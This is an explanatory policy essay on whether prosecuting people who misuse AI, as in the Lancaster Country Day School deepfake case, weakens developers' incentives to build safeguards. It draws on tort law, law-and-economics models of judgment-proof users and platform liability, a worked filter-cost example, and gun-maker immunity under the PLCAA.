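# Does punishing people who misuse AI weaken the pressure on developers to build in safeguards?

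## Who can be held responsible when a product is misused

When someone commits a crime with an AI model, a government can punish that person, require the company that trained the model to make the crime harder to commit, or do both. Punishing the person is usually simpler, since fraud, hacking and child abuse were crimes long before chatbots existed. But a company may have less reason to prevent a harm if someone else is held responsible for it. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others bear the consequences. Lawmakers and courts argued over the same problem with guns, spyware and online platforms before it arose with AI developers.

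A school case from Pennsylvania involves all the parties. Two boys at Lancaster Country Day School used AI to make nude pictures of girls they knew. The boys, who were 14 at the time, later admitted making about 350 images, which showed at least 59 girls under 18 (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). These pictures are sexual deepfakes, which are sexual or nude images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent.

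In March 2026 a county judge adjudicated both boys on 59 felony counts, News From The States reported, and ordered each to serve six months of probation and pay $12,000 in restitution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In June more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued the school and several AI companies in federal court, Law360 reported in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The families still could not name the AI companies when they filed a second amended complaint on November 23, which listed the companies as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10", according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026).

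The last party to consider is the site that spreads the picture. The families allege that the images travelled through services including Discord, a chat platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects such services from liability for what their users post. A newer federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires them to remove an intimate image once they are notified of it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* explains.

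### The legal terms

An end-user offence is a crime committed by a product's user rather than its maker. AI changes little about how such crimes are prosecuted. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a prosecutor has to show that the person did the forbidden act with the required intent, and help from a chatbot matters no more than help from a human accomplice. Legislatures have still written new offences. Fortune (2024) reported on a Pennsylvania law that expressly criminalises making or sharing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The law took effect in late December 2024, but the Lancaster families say the images were made from November 2023 to at least May 2024, so the boys' felony counts presumably rest on older law.

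Maker liability is a maker's legal duty to pay, or to face a penalty, for harm done with its product. ("Maker" covers guns, spyware and all other products; a "developer" is the company or group that trains an AI model.) Victims most often sue for negligence, which requires proving that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that courts define reasonable care very narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip justified driving so large a car. Weil thinks a developer that runs the usual tests before release will probably owe nothing when someone gets around its protections and uses the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the protections were weak. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*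 (2026), has more faith in negligence and wants courts to extend it, so that when a model behaves much as a criminal would, a jury could find fault without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

A victim can also claim that the product's design was defective. According to Lawfare, US product liability law exists to push producers to test their products and add precautions before selling them. Since 1998, the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for judges, has advised them to decide design claims by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in Hyperdimensional, describes this test as closer to negligence than to strict liability, under which a producer pays regardless of fault.

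Regulatory duties apply even when no one has been harmed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face civil penalties.

Prosecutors can in principle charge a maker too, but liability is hard to establish. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) found that when users generate child abuse images, the provider would mainly face liability for assisting another person's crime (secondary liability). US law requires intent for this. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation; two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official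 warnings, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The developer of a general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

Two further rules can protect a maker that would otherwise be liable. An immunity bars a claim that ordinary law would allow, however careless the maker was. Examples are Section 230 and the 2005 federal act that shields gun makers and dealers when criminals use their products. A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as ending the responsibility of those who acted earlier. Whether an act qualifies depends on the facts, and the defense is weaker the more easily the maker could have foreseen the act.

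Developers also try to settle by contract who is responsible. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of several generative AI services and found that all of them make the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs. Those terms may bind a boy who requests a picture of a girl, but they can't bind the girl, because she never agreed to them.

### What a developer can build in

A safeguard is a feature that a developer builds into a product or model to make misuse harder to commit or easier to trace. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, and they can run filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model produces. They can also check who the user is. OpenAI, for instance, lets people verify their identity to use its models for risky cybersecurity work. Logs record what users asked for, and visible or hidden marks on outputs let other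 people tell that a picture came from an AI tool. More unusually, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a less capable model to answer queries on some sensitive topics.

Most of this works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. As Ramakrishnan describes, the developer can then monitor how people use the model, correct its behaviour and suspend accounts. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, loses all of that control. Anyone can download the weights and run the model at home with no filter, account or log. The downloaded model still refuses some requests, but a little further training removes those refusals, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to prevent this. Whoever runs the model can also leave the marks off its output.

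Outside researchers need a model's published weights for some kinds of safety work, and downloadable models reduce the power of a few large companies. But the developer has to do its safety work before release. After that, misuse can be limited only through the sites that distribute the model, the sites that host the results, and the user. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argued that the choices of developers and model-sharing sites predictably affect later misuse. Once a model is on thousands of private machines, though, prosecuting users may be the main option a state still has.

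### How punishing users could weaken safeguards, or strengthen them

The claim is that when a state starts punishing users for some kind of misuse, developers add fewer safeguards, or add them later, than they would have if the state had left users alone. It is false if developers add safeguards just as fast, and if they add them faster, punishing users has the opposite effect.

The idea comes from the economics of accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), following the economist Steven Shavell, argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. But punishing one party doesn't by itself free another from liability. The Lancaster boys got probation in March, and the families still filed a lawsuit in June. So the claim holds only if punishing the user somehow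 reduces the maker's liability, which could happen in three ways.

A user's crime can relieve the maker of legal liability, either because a court treats the crime as a superseding cause or because a statute makes it a condition of the maker's immunity.

Punishing users can also weaken developers' financial incentive to build safeguards, because it leaves less harm for the safeguards to prevent. If people would make 1,000 sexual deepfakes a year with some tool, a filter that blocks half of them prevents 500. If prosecutions scare off 800 of the 1,000, the same filter at the same cost prevents only 100, and a developer that has to pay for each image has only a fifth of its former incentive to build it. This doesn't affect a developer that never had to pay for the harm. Fewer safeguards also need not mean more harm, since prosecution without the filter leaves 200 images, while the filter without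 prosecution leaves 500. Economists have formal models of how two parties share the work of preventing harm, and much in these models depends on whether the state catches the user and whether the user can pay.

The last of the three channels is political. After passing a law against deepfakes, lawmakers may feel they have dealt with the problem, and voters may agree. This channel is the hardest to observe because its effect is that lawmakers don't pass a law on developers.

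Some people would count these effects as benefits. The Institute for Law & AI lists as one advantage of punishing users that developers can keep releasing general-purpose tools without bearing full responsibility for every abuse.

Punishing users could also increase the pressure on developers, in which case punishment and required safeguards would each make the other work better. According to the same primer, the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the sentence. People who misuse AI can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers, so a state that wants to convict them has a reason to want safeguards that produce evidence, such as logs and account checks. Police in the Lancaster case used a search warrant to obtain a teenager's iPhone. A durable mark on the images might have given the families the name of a company to sue.

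Making a misuse of AI a crime also helps define the harm that developers can be required to prevent. A duty to prevent "harmful images" invites disputes about which images count, whereas a duty to prevent images that are already illegal to make has a ready definition. Secondary liability also requires an offence, since nobody can be an accomplice to something that isn't a crime. A law aimed only at users may therefore be a first step towards holding developers responsible.

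### Who should answer for it

Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He was opposing a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities law with their tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He points out that a brokerage already has a compliance team, and that even an amateur can get advice about one trade for less than a developer would spend guarding against every possible violation. He also expects plaintiffs to sue the developer because it has money, so that it would regularly pay for other people's wrongs. The US Justice Department has taken a similar position on criminal charges. In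 August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools without criminal intent "should not be held responsible for someone else's misuse of those tools".

Solowey's argument is about securities, and it applies only partly to deepfakes. It is stronger for deepfakes in one respect, because a boy can easily avoid the harm without legal advice by leaving a classmate's photograph alone. But it depends on the assumption that people who can easily avoid a harm will do so once they are liable for it, which is shaky for 14-year-olds.

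Weil would make developers pay damages even when they have followed best practice. Developers know the weak points of their systems better than any regulator does, and he thinks there is an important difference between AI and guns, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas developers are already building protections against misuse into their models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) also count these protections among the precautions developers can take. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model.

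Much of this disagreement is about the burden of preventing misuse, which varies with the type of misuse. A developer builds a filter once and it checks every request, while prosecutors have to find offenders one at a time. But determined users adapt, and a filter strict enough to stop them may also block many people with honest purposes. Almost no one has an honest purpose for requesting nude pictures of real children, whereas most questions about trading or virology are honest. The least-cost principle doesn't settle who should be liable even for such pictures. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the principle may point to the user where the misuse is intentional, and that liability along the whole production chain may suit material that is harmful in any context, such as child abuse images. Both suggestions apply to the Lancaster pictures, which were an intentional misuse and harmful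 in any context.

A court can hold both the user and the developer liable, so only evidence can show whether punishing one changes how the other behaves. Anyone who offers a case as evidence has to answer four questions about it.

1. Was the user's act already a crime? If it was, a new offence changes little, and it can't take much of the credit or blame for what makers did next.
2. What duty did the maker have? A maker that faced no liability and no regulator had little legal pressure to lose.
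3. Did safeguards change, and when? This is often hard to establish. *Video Deepfake Abuse* could not directly link particular company choices to later harm, because developers disclosed so little about their precautions. Those who disclose more also attract more criticism, which rewards silence.
4. What else could explain the change? A developer may add a filter because of a newspaper story or a lawsuit in another state, or because filters have become cheap.

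The Lancaster case resolves only the question of the users' crime. While the AI companies involved remain unnamed, an outsider reading the complaint can't find out what duties they had or whether any of them changed its tool after the boys were sentenced.

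## What economic theory predicts when misusers cannot pay or are not caught

The two Lancaster boys owe $24,000 in restitution between them, about $400 for each girl if the 59 share it equally. A court could order a teenager to pay far more, but it can't collect money he doesn't have. Economists call people who can't pay for the harm they cause judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such people behave. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. So they take too little care, and below some level of wealth they take none at all. They also do too many risky things. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, since it can lose only the $100 million.

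The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A careful person owes nothing under negligence, so even someone fairly poor may find it worth being careful. Shavell also discussed remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, extending liability to someone who has money and some control over the person who might cause harm, and criminal punishment. People with nothing to lose financially may still fear prison, though imprisoning them is costly for everyone else.

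### When the maker should pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when the maker of a product should be liable for harm its users do to others. They wrote while many victims were suing gun makers. In their model, a product sometimes injures a bystander. The chance of an injury, π(x, y), depends on x, what the maker spends on making each unit safe, and y, how much care the user takes. More of either makes an injury less likely. Each injury does harm d, so a unit costs society x + y + π(x, y)d. The law decides how much of d the user pays and how much the maker pays. Makers compete until none earns more than its costs, and buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it.

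If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to make them pay and not hold the maker liable (Proposition 1). Makers still have a reason to add safeguards, because their customers will want them. Suppose a lock adds $4 to the cost of a gun and reduces the expected harm to bystanders by $6. A buyer who will have to pay for that harm would rather pay $4 more for the gun, so a maker that leaves the lock off loses the sale.

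If the buyer can pay at most 5% of the harm, the $4 lock saves him only 30 cents in expected damages, so he won't pay for it and nobody makes guns with locks. Hay and Spier recommend residual liability here, under which the user pays first and the maker pays whatever the user cannot (Proposition 2). Fitting the lock then saves the maker $5.70 in expected damages, so it fits the lock. The price of the gun also rises to cover the remaining damages, and people buy fewer guns, which is efficient because the price now reflects the harm. The user still takes too little care because he pays only a small part of the damages, but making him pay what he can gives him some reason to be careful.

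In this model, moral hazard depends on the total that the user and the maker pay between them. If the user's share rises and the maker's falls by the same amount, at least one of them still has a reason to want safeguards. Safeguards weaken when part of the harm falls on neither of them.

### People who are hard to catch

Someone who misuses AI may have plenty of money but be hard to find. Hay and Spier remark in a footnote that this leads to similar results to being unable to pay. A man who does $100,000 of harm but has only $5,000 can lose at most $5,000, which is also the expected loss of a rich man with a 5% chance of having to pay in full.

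*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) showed that being unable to pay and being unlikely to be caught have the same effect on care only when taking care makes harm less likely but not smaller, and doesn't use up money that the victim could have collected. Hay and Spier's model is close to this, since the harm is always d, but in AI misuse the amount of harm often depends on what the misuser does. A boy who has made a fake nude can show it to one friend or to the whole school. If he has only $5,000, he loses $5,000 whether he does $50,000 of harm or $100,000. A rich man with a 5% chance of being caught expects to lose $2,500 for the smaller harm and $5,000 for the larger, so he still has some reason to limit the harm.

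The distinction between misusers who cannot pay and those who are not caught matters even more for criminal law. Prison may well deter someone who is too poor to pay damages but expects to be caught. It will do little to deter anyone, rich or poor, who doesn't expect to be caught. Hay and Spier say that criminal penalties could be added to their model and would be useful, but that civil and criminal threats combined are still generally too weak to make people behave efficiently. In the working-paper version, Hay and Spier (2003) explain that criminal penalties cost money and often fail, and that some people can't be deterred by any threat a state could realistically make. They add that a higher price might stop a few of these people by putting the product out of their reach, but this argument has little force for AI tools that are free to use.

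### Harmless buyers who leave

The analysis so far has assumed that all buyers are alike. When they differ, making the maker pay for the harm can do real damage, as in a numerical example from Hay and Spier. A product costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. No buyer could pay any damages, and sellers can't tell the two groups apart.

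If the maker owes nothing, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. If the maker has to pay for the harm, which averages $3 a unit, the price would have to be $13, one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They leave, and the price rises to $310 because only the harmful buyers remain. The harmful buyers still buy, so the rule prevents no harm, and the total net benefit among 100 people falls from about $296 to one cent.

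The ranking here is the same whether or not the $310.01 that a criminal gets out of his crime counts as a benefit, because the harmful buyer buys under both rules. Hay and Spier concede that counting it is debatable.

In general, residual liability does better than making only the user liable if harmful buyers react more to price than other buyers do. If they react less, it may do better or worse (Propositions 3 and 4). When only some buyers can pay damages, residual liability also leaves the solvent ones with products safer than they need, because the price of a less safe product would include damages owed by other buyers. Residual liability is still the better rule if enough buyers are insolvent.

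The $10 example is biased in one respect, since it assumes that neither the maker nor the user can make the harm less likely. An AI developer can do so by refusing some requests. But refusals can drive away harmless users, much as a price rise does, so it would be useful to know whether refusals deter harmless users or harmful ones more easily.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Without any safeguard, people would misuse an image model 100 times a year and do $100,000 of harm each time. A basic filter costs the developer $1 million a year and stops half the attempts. A strong one costs $2.5 million a year and stops 80%. Users pay for 5% of the remaining harm and the developer pays for the rest.

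With no filter, the developer would owe $9.5 million. Its total cost, including damages, would be $5.75 million with the basic filter and $4.4 million with the strong one. The developer therefore builds the strong filter, and 20 misuses a year get through.

Now the state starts to prosecute users, and some of them are scared off. If 80 attempts remain, the strong filter is still the cheaper choice for the developer. But the extra $1.5 million it costs has to pay for itself in harm prevented, and below about 53 attempts it no longer does, so the developer switches to the basic filter. (For society as a whole the switch should come at 50. The small gap exists because the developer doesn't count the 5% that users pay.)

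| Attempts a year | Developer builds | Misuses that succeed | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no prosecutions | strong filter | 20 | $4.5m |
| 80 | strong filter | 16 | $4.1m |
| 50 | basic filter | 25 | $3.5m |
| 40 | basic filter | 20 | $3.0m |
| 80, developer immune | nothing | 80 | $8.0m |

At 40 attempts, the developer has weakened its safeguards because the state punished users, as the moral hazard claim predicts. Society is still better off, because the basic filter costs $3.0 million in total, including the harm it lets through, compared with $3.3 million for the strong one.

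The victims may see this differently. The strong filter with 100 attempts and the basic filter with 40 both leave 20 people hurt, so the whole saving of $1.5 million is money the developer no longer spends on filtering. With 50 attempts and the basic filter, there are 25 victims, more than before anyone was prosecuted. The total cost is still lower than it was, but if the misuse is sexual images of children, few people would accept five more victims in exchange for a cheaper filter. Anyone who rejects that trade must think $100,000 is too low a figure for the harm. A developer that had to pay the higher figure would keep the strong filter for longer.

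The new offence might come with a rule that frees the developer from liability whenever a user has broken the law, as the 2005 federal act often does for gun makers. Prosecution would still reduce attempts to 80, but the developer would owe nothing, so it would build no filter and all 80 would succeed. Society would bear $8.0 million, compared with $4.1 million under the offence without immunity and $4.5 million with no offence at all. The offence and immunity together would leave society better off than no offence only if prosecution alone brought attempts below 45.

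Even without an immunity, a developer can also avoid much of its liability if a jury puts most of the blame on the user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors shifted blame from AI systems to the people who used them. Suppose the jury in the worked example assigns 60% of the fault to a user who can't pay, and the developer owes only its own 40%. At 100 attempts, the basic filter now costs the developer $3.0 million and the strong one $3.3 million. The developer chooses the basic filter, and 50 misuses succeed instead of 20. The study proposes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full sum from any party at fault and so restores something close to residual liability. That wouldn't help where jurors moved the blame onto the victim alone, as happened in 24% of the study's records.

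### Safeguards that help to catch people

Unlike a filter, a log doesn't stop anyone by itself, and it deters almost no one if the misuse isn't a crime.

Suppose logging costs the developer $300,000 a year. Until the state makes misuse an offence, the developer has no reason to pay for it. Once misuse is an offence, attempts fall from 100 to 90 without logs, because the police catch few offenders, and to 60 with logs, because they catch many more. With the strong filter in place, the developer's yearly cost is $4.21 million without logging and $3.94 million with it, so it adds logging, and successful misuses fall from 18 to 12. The offence has led the developer to build a safeguard it would not otherwise have built, and that safeguard has made the offence enforceable. Logs help with offenders who are hard to find, and prison with those who have no money.

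This works only if the developer has to pay for harm. An immune developer saves nothing by deterring people and won't spend the $300,000. A liable developer may still hesitate to keep logs, because they record what it knew as well as what the user did. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that if a system's logs flagged a possible harm, a court should treat the developer as having known about it. A developer that expects such a rule has a reason to log less. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) makes a related point about medicine, where developers can design the records that their liability will later depend on. A state that wants logs may therefore have to require them.

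### Recent models of platforms and AI

In Hay and Spier's model, the maker has no contact with its product after selling it. An AI company that runs its own model is more like an online platform, which can monitor its participants and remove them. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, modelled a platform that hosts honest advertisers and fraudsters. (They call both "firms" and the victims "users".) The platform can charge a higher fee or spend money on auditing to find and block fraudsters.

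If the fraudsters can pay little and the platform owes nothing, the platform doesn't audit, because it earns the same fee from a fraudster as from anyone else. It starts to audit once its liability is high enough that it loses money on each fraudster. After that, raising the fraudsters' liability makes the platform audit more, which is the opposite of moral hazard. This happens because honest advertisers also cause some harm, so higher liability makes them less willing to pay for access and the platform has to lower its fee. Each fraudster then brings in less money to offset the damages the platform owes.

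This doesn't refute the worked example, because this part of Hua and Spier's model assumes that fraudsters come to the platform whatever the penalty. Punishing them therefore can't reduce the work left to the platform. That assumption may fit organised fraud rings better than schoolboys.

Hua and Spier also find that wrongdoer and platform liability are "substitutes", meaning that lawmakers should lower platform liability when fraudsters have to pay more, because otherwise the platform would spend too much on auditing. On retail sites, where buyers can decline a purchase, the two can instead be complements, so the best level of platform liability rises with the sellers' liability. This happens when buyers already take a large part of the harm into account. Neither result supports freeing the platform from all liability while the wrongdoers are nearly judgment-proof. Spier and Van Loo (2024)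 reach a similar view of existing US law. They argue that a broad shield for platforms has no economic justification once one accounts for automated monitoring and the money platforms make from bad actors.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) comes closer to the moral hazard claim. It models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standards would, presumably because the creator can leave more of the safety work to a specialist who now has to do it. Suitable standards for both make the product safer than standards for either one alone.

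Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a similar supply chain and found no such backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model, which had simpler costs and left out competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, several competing firms build on one developer's AI and bear the cost of accidents. Higher fines for accidents make those firms willing to pay more for safe AI, and total spending on safety rises. The developer may still spend too little, because it must bargain over its fee and collects only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers.

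Both of these economic models are about businesses that want to avoid accidents. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't give bad legal advice, but a fraudster won't pay extra for one that refuses to help with fraud. So where most customers are businesses, punishing whoever deploys the AI could well strengthen demand for safeguards. There is much less reason to expect this for a cheap image generator whose customers want the pictures a filter would block.

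Proposition 1 in Hay and Spier's model depends on customers being able to see what they are buying. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume instead that nobody outside the company can observe how much a developer invests in accuracy. If only users are liable, they make good decisions about when to use the AI and when to check its answers, but the developer has no reason to invest unless it is itself liable. The paper therefore favours making only users liable just when this gets people to check the AI's output and the checking is important. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that users should bear full liability unless they overestimate how accurate the AI is. Both papers deal with honest mistakes. A user who intends harm won't check the output for the victim's sake, so making that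 user solely liable loses its main advantage.

Still, more liability is not always better. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker that both use AI to search for holes in the bank's software. The bank may get access to the AI first, which gives it time to repair them. If the bank has to pay for more of the harm, it repairs more, but the attacker expects this and hurries, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. In that case, partial liability may be best.

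### Where the theory fits AI badly

Residual liability depends on the developer always being able to pay, which is a reasonable assumption for fake nudes and most fraud. But no company could pay for a pandemic that someone used its model to help start, so the developer would be judgment-proof, like Shavell's electricity company. It would have an incentive to prevent harm only up to the value of its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that this effect is real, and adds that a judgment-proof firm won't buy insurance unless the state requires it, because it would be paying to cover losses it would never bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can see how careful their customers are and to weaken it if they can't.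 Few insurers today could judge how well a developer guards against biological misuse. For harms of this size, a direct duty to build the safeguard looks more promising than any way of dividing damages.

The economic models also fit badly when a developer gives an AI model away for free. The developer has no price to raise to cover expected damages, and users can remove the safeguards, which is not possible in Hay and Spier's model. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) rejects the view that developers deserve lighter treatment for donating a model to the public, comparing it to the old, discredited rule that charities owed nothing to the people they injured. But if a careful developer declines to publish and a careless one abroad publishes anyway, liability at home may change little except who releases the model.

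The worked example also leaves out reputation. Its immune developer builds nothing because it loses nothing from misuse, but a real company may lose customers after a scandal. Suppose each successful misuse costs the developer $30,000 in lost business. At 80 attempts, the basic filter is then worth building even if the developer is immune, but the strong one isn't. If the loss is below $25,000, the developer again builds nothing. The size of the loss probably depends on whom the public blames, so a well-publicised prosecution of the user could reduce it to less than $25,000 without changing the developer's legal position.

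## Firearms: immunity when the shooter broke the law

American gun makers have immunity close to that in the worked example. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which Congress passed in October 2005, bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over harm caused by someone else's illegal use of a gun. Because this protection depends on the user's offence, the act is the clearest American example of the legal channel.

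### The lawsuits before the act

In October 1998 New Orleans sued a group of gun makers for selling pistols without locks and other devices that would stop children and thieves from firing them. Chicago, which banned handguns, sued soon afterwards because makers kept supplying suburban shops that sold to its residents. More than 30 cities and counties brought suits over gun design or sales, and many asked for the cost of policing and hospital care.

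Most of the suits failed. Many judges thought that a lawful sale was too remote from a later shooting to make the seller liable, and the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claims in 2004. Legislatures stopped other suits. Louisiana passed a law to block the one brought by New Orleans, and around 30 states had some kind of legal shield for the gun industry before Congress acted.

The suits did produce one large concession. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the best-known American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several cities. The company promised to ship its handguns with external locks, to build locks into them within two years, to spend 2% of its gun revenue on developing guns that only an authorised user could fire, and to hold its dealers to a code of conduct. In return, the federal government and the cities would not pursue it in court.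 The National Rifle Association denounced the company, gun owners boycotted it, and no other large maker signed. In 2001 Smith & Wesson's British parent, which had paid about $112 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement.

Smith & Wesson's agreement is decent evidence that the threat of liability can get a maker to promise safeguards, although the company was also under pressure from the White House. In Hay and Spier's model, buyers who don't bear the cost of harm merely refuse to pay for a lock. Many of Smith & Wesson's customers went further and punished the company for agreeing to one, though they may have objected to the deal with Bill Clinton rather than to the lock itself.

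### What the act bars

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, bars civil suits against a maker, seller or trade association for harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition by the person suing or by a third party. The bar covers claims for damages, fines and court orders, and the law required judges to dismiss suits already under way. "Unlawful misuse" includes breaking any statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of guns, even one that carries no criminal penalty.

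There are six exceptions. Under two narrow ones, victims can sue someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a crime, and the US Attorney General can enforce federal gun law. Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty. Victims can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was dangerous, or whose violation of a safety law counts as negligence in itself. They can also sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough to it for legal responsibility. Lawyers call this the predicate exception because the suit depends on a violation of another law.

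The exception for defects matters most for safeguards. It lets a victim sue over a defect in a gun's design or manufacture if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, courts must treat that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury.

Unlike the ordinary superseding-cause defense, this limit applies no matter how foreseeable the crime was. Even if a maker knows how people will misuse its pistol and how to prevent it, the victim loses if the misuse was a crime.

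### The death of Josh Adames

The Illinois Supreme Court's *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009) is the standard example. On May 5, 2001, 13-year-old Billy Swan was home alone and found three guns in his parents' closet. One was a Beretta 92FS pistol that belonged to his father, a Cook County correctional officer. When his friend Josh Adames came over, Billy took out the magazine, which holds the bullets, and put it in his pocket. He didn't know one bullet was still in the chamber. He pointed the pistol at Josh, pulled the trigger in play and killed him.

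A magazine disconnect, which dates from 1910, stops a pistol from firing once the magazine is out. Beretta's own witnesses testified that it would have added at most $10 to the price of a $500 gun and agreed that it would have prevented the shooting. Beretta had already sold versions of the pistol with a disconnect to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and New York City's correction department. An expert for the Adames family cited a survey of 1,200 people in which about a third either thought a pistol could not fire without its magazine or didn't know whether it could.

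Beretta said it left the device off the 92FS because there was no market demand for it. Hay and Spier's model predicts this when buyers pay for little of the harm to others. But most police agencies also had a good reason not to want the device, since an officer who accidentally released the magazine in a fight would be holding a gun that didn't work.

A juvenile court found that Billy had committed involuntary manslaughter and reckless discharge of a firearm, and put him on probation. Prosecutors charged Billy's father, who was acquitted, with storing the gun improperly. Josh's parents sued Beretta over the design and over its failure to warn users that the pistol could fire without a magazine.

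The court rejected all of the plaintiffs' arguments that the PLCAA should not apply. They argued that a juvenile finding is not a conviction, but the court answered that Congress had required a conviction in one of the PLCAA's exceptions and not in the provision at issue. They argued that Billy never meant to fire, but the court held that his act was volitional because he chose to point the gun and pull the trigger, whatever he expected to happen. They also argued that his act was not the only cause of the death. The court did not dispute this, but held that the PLCAA requires judges to treat the crime as the sole cause, whether or not it was. Beretta was therefore immune from both the design claim and the warning claim.

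People who cite the case against the PLCAA tend to leave out its history. Beretta had won in the trial court two months before the act became law. The intermediate appeals court upheld that result on the design claim, finding that the pistol was not unreasonably dangerous under ordinary Illinois law, and revived only the claim about warnings. The family asked the Illinois Supreme Court to reconsider the design ruling, but the court found immunity and so didn't need to. The PLCAA therefore denied the family a trial about warnings and a last chance to argue about the missing safety, but the design claim had already lost in both lower courts. Immunity also can't explain why the pistol lacked a disconnect, since Josh died four years before Congress passed the act.

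The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc.* (2025) is better evidence of what the act does by itself. In 2016 a 14-year-old killed 13-year-old J.R. Gustafson with a Springfield Armory pistol in almost the same way, believing that removing the magazine had unloaded it. The trial court dismissed the suit under the PLCAA before hearing evidence about the gun. An intermediate court reversed in 2022, with its nine judges split over their reasons. In March 2025 the state's highest court followed the Illinois reasoning, held that the act was constitutional and restored the dismissal, so no court ever considered whether the pistol was defective.

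### How a new offence can widen immunity

Where a maker's immunity depends on whether the user broke the law, a legislature can expand that immunity by creating an offence for users. A Kansas case is a direct example.

André Lewis was waiting at a red light when he offered to show his friend Marquise Johnson how fast he could take his Beretta pistol apart. He had removed the magazine and thought he had to pull the trigger to take off the slide. The bullet left in the chamber hit Johnson, who lost his left leg above the knee. Police and prosecutors investigated but never charged Lewis. Johnson sued Beretta and the shop that sold the gun, arguing that the pistol should have had a magazine disconnect and an indicator showing when it was loaded.

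In *Johnson v. Bass Pro Outdoor World* (2025), the Kansas Supreme Court acknowledged that it would ordinarily have had to let the case continue, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind and it was disputed whether Lewis had been reckless. But Kansas also makes it a crime to fire a gun on a public road, whatever the shooter's state of mind. Lewis was on a public road, so he had committed an offence, and the act protected Beretta's American company and the shop. If he had pulled the trigger in a private driveway, a jury might have had to decide whether he was reckless before the defendants could claim immunity. The legislators who made firing on a public road a crime were presumably thinking about people who shoot from roads, not about the design of pistols.

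Lewis was never punished, but this did not affect the immunity. A federal court in Arizona likewise found a maker immune in *Travieso v. Glock* (2021), although no one had charged the 14-year-old girl who fired the gun. The immunity depends on the shooter's act being an offence, whether or not anyone is punished for it. Convicting more shooters therefore gives gun makers no extra protection, but passing a new criminal law may, even if no prosecutor ever uses it.

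Not every offence works this way. Everytown Law's *Product Defect Exception*, a guide for lawyers who sue the gun industry, collects cases in which makers cited different kinds of crime.

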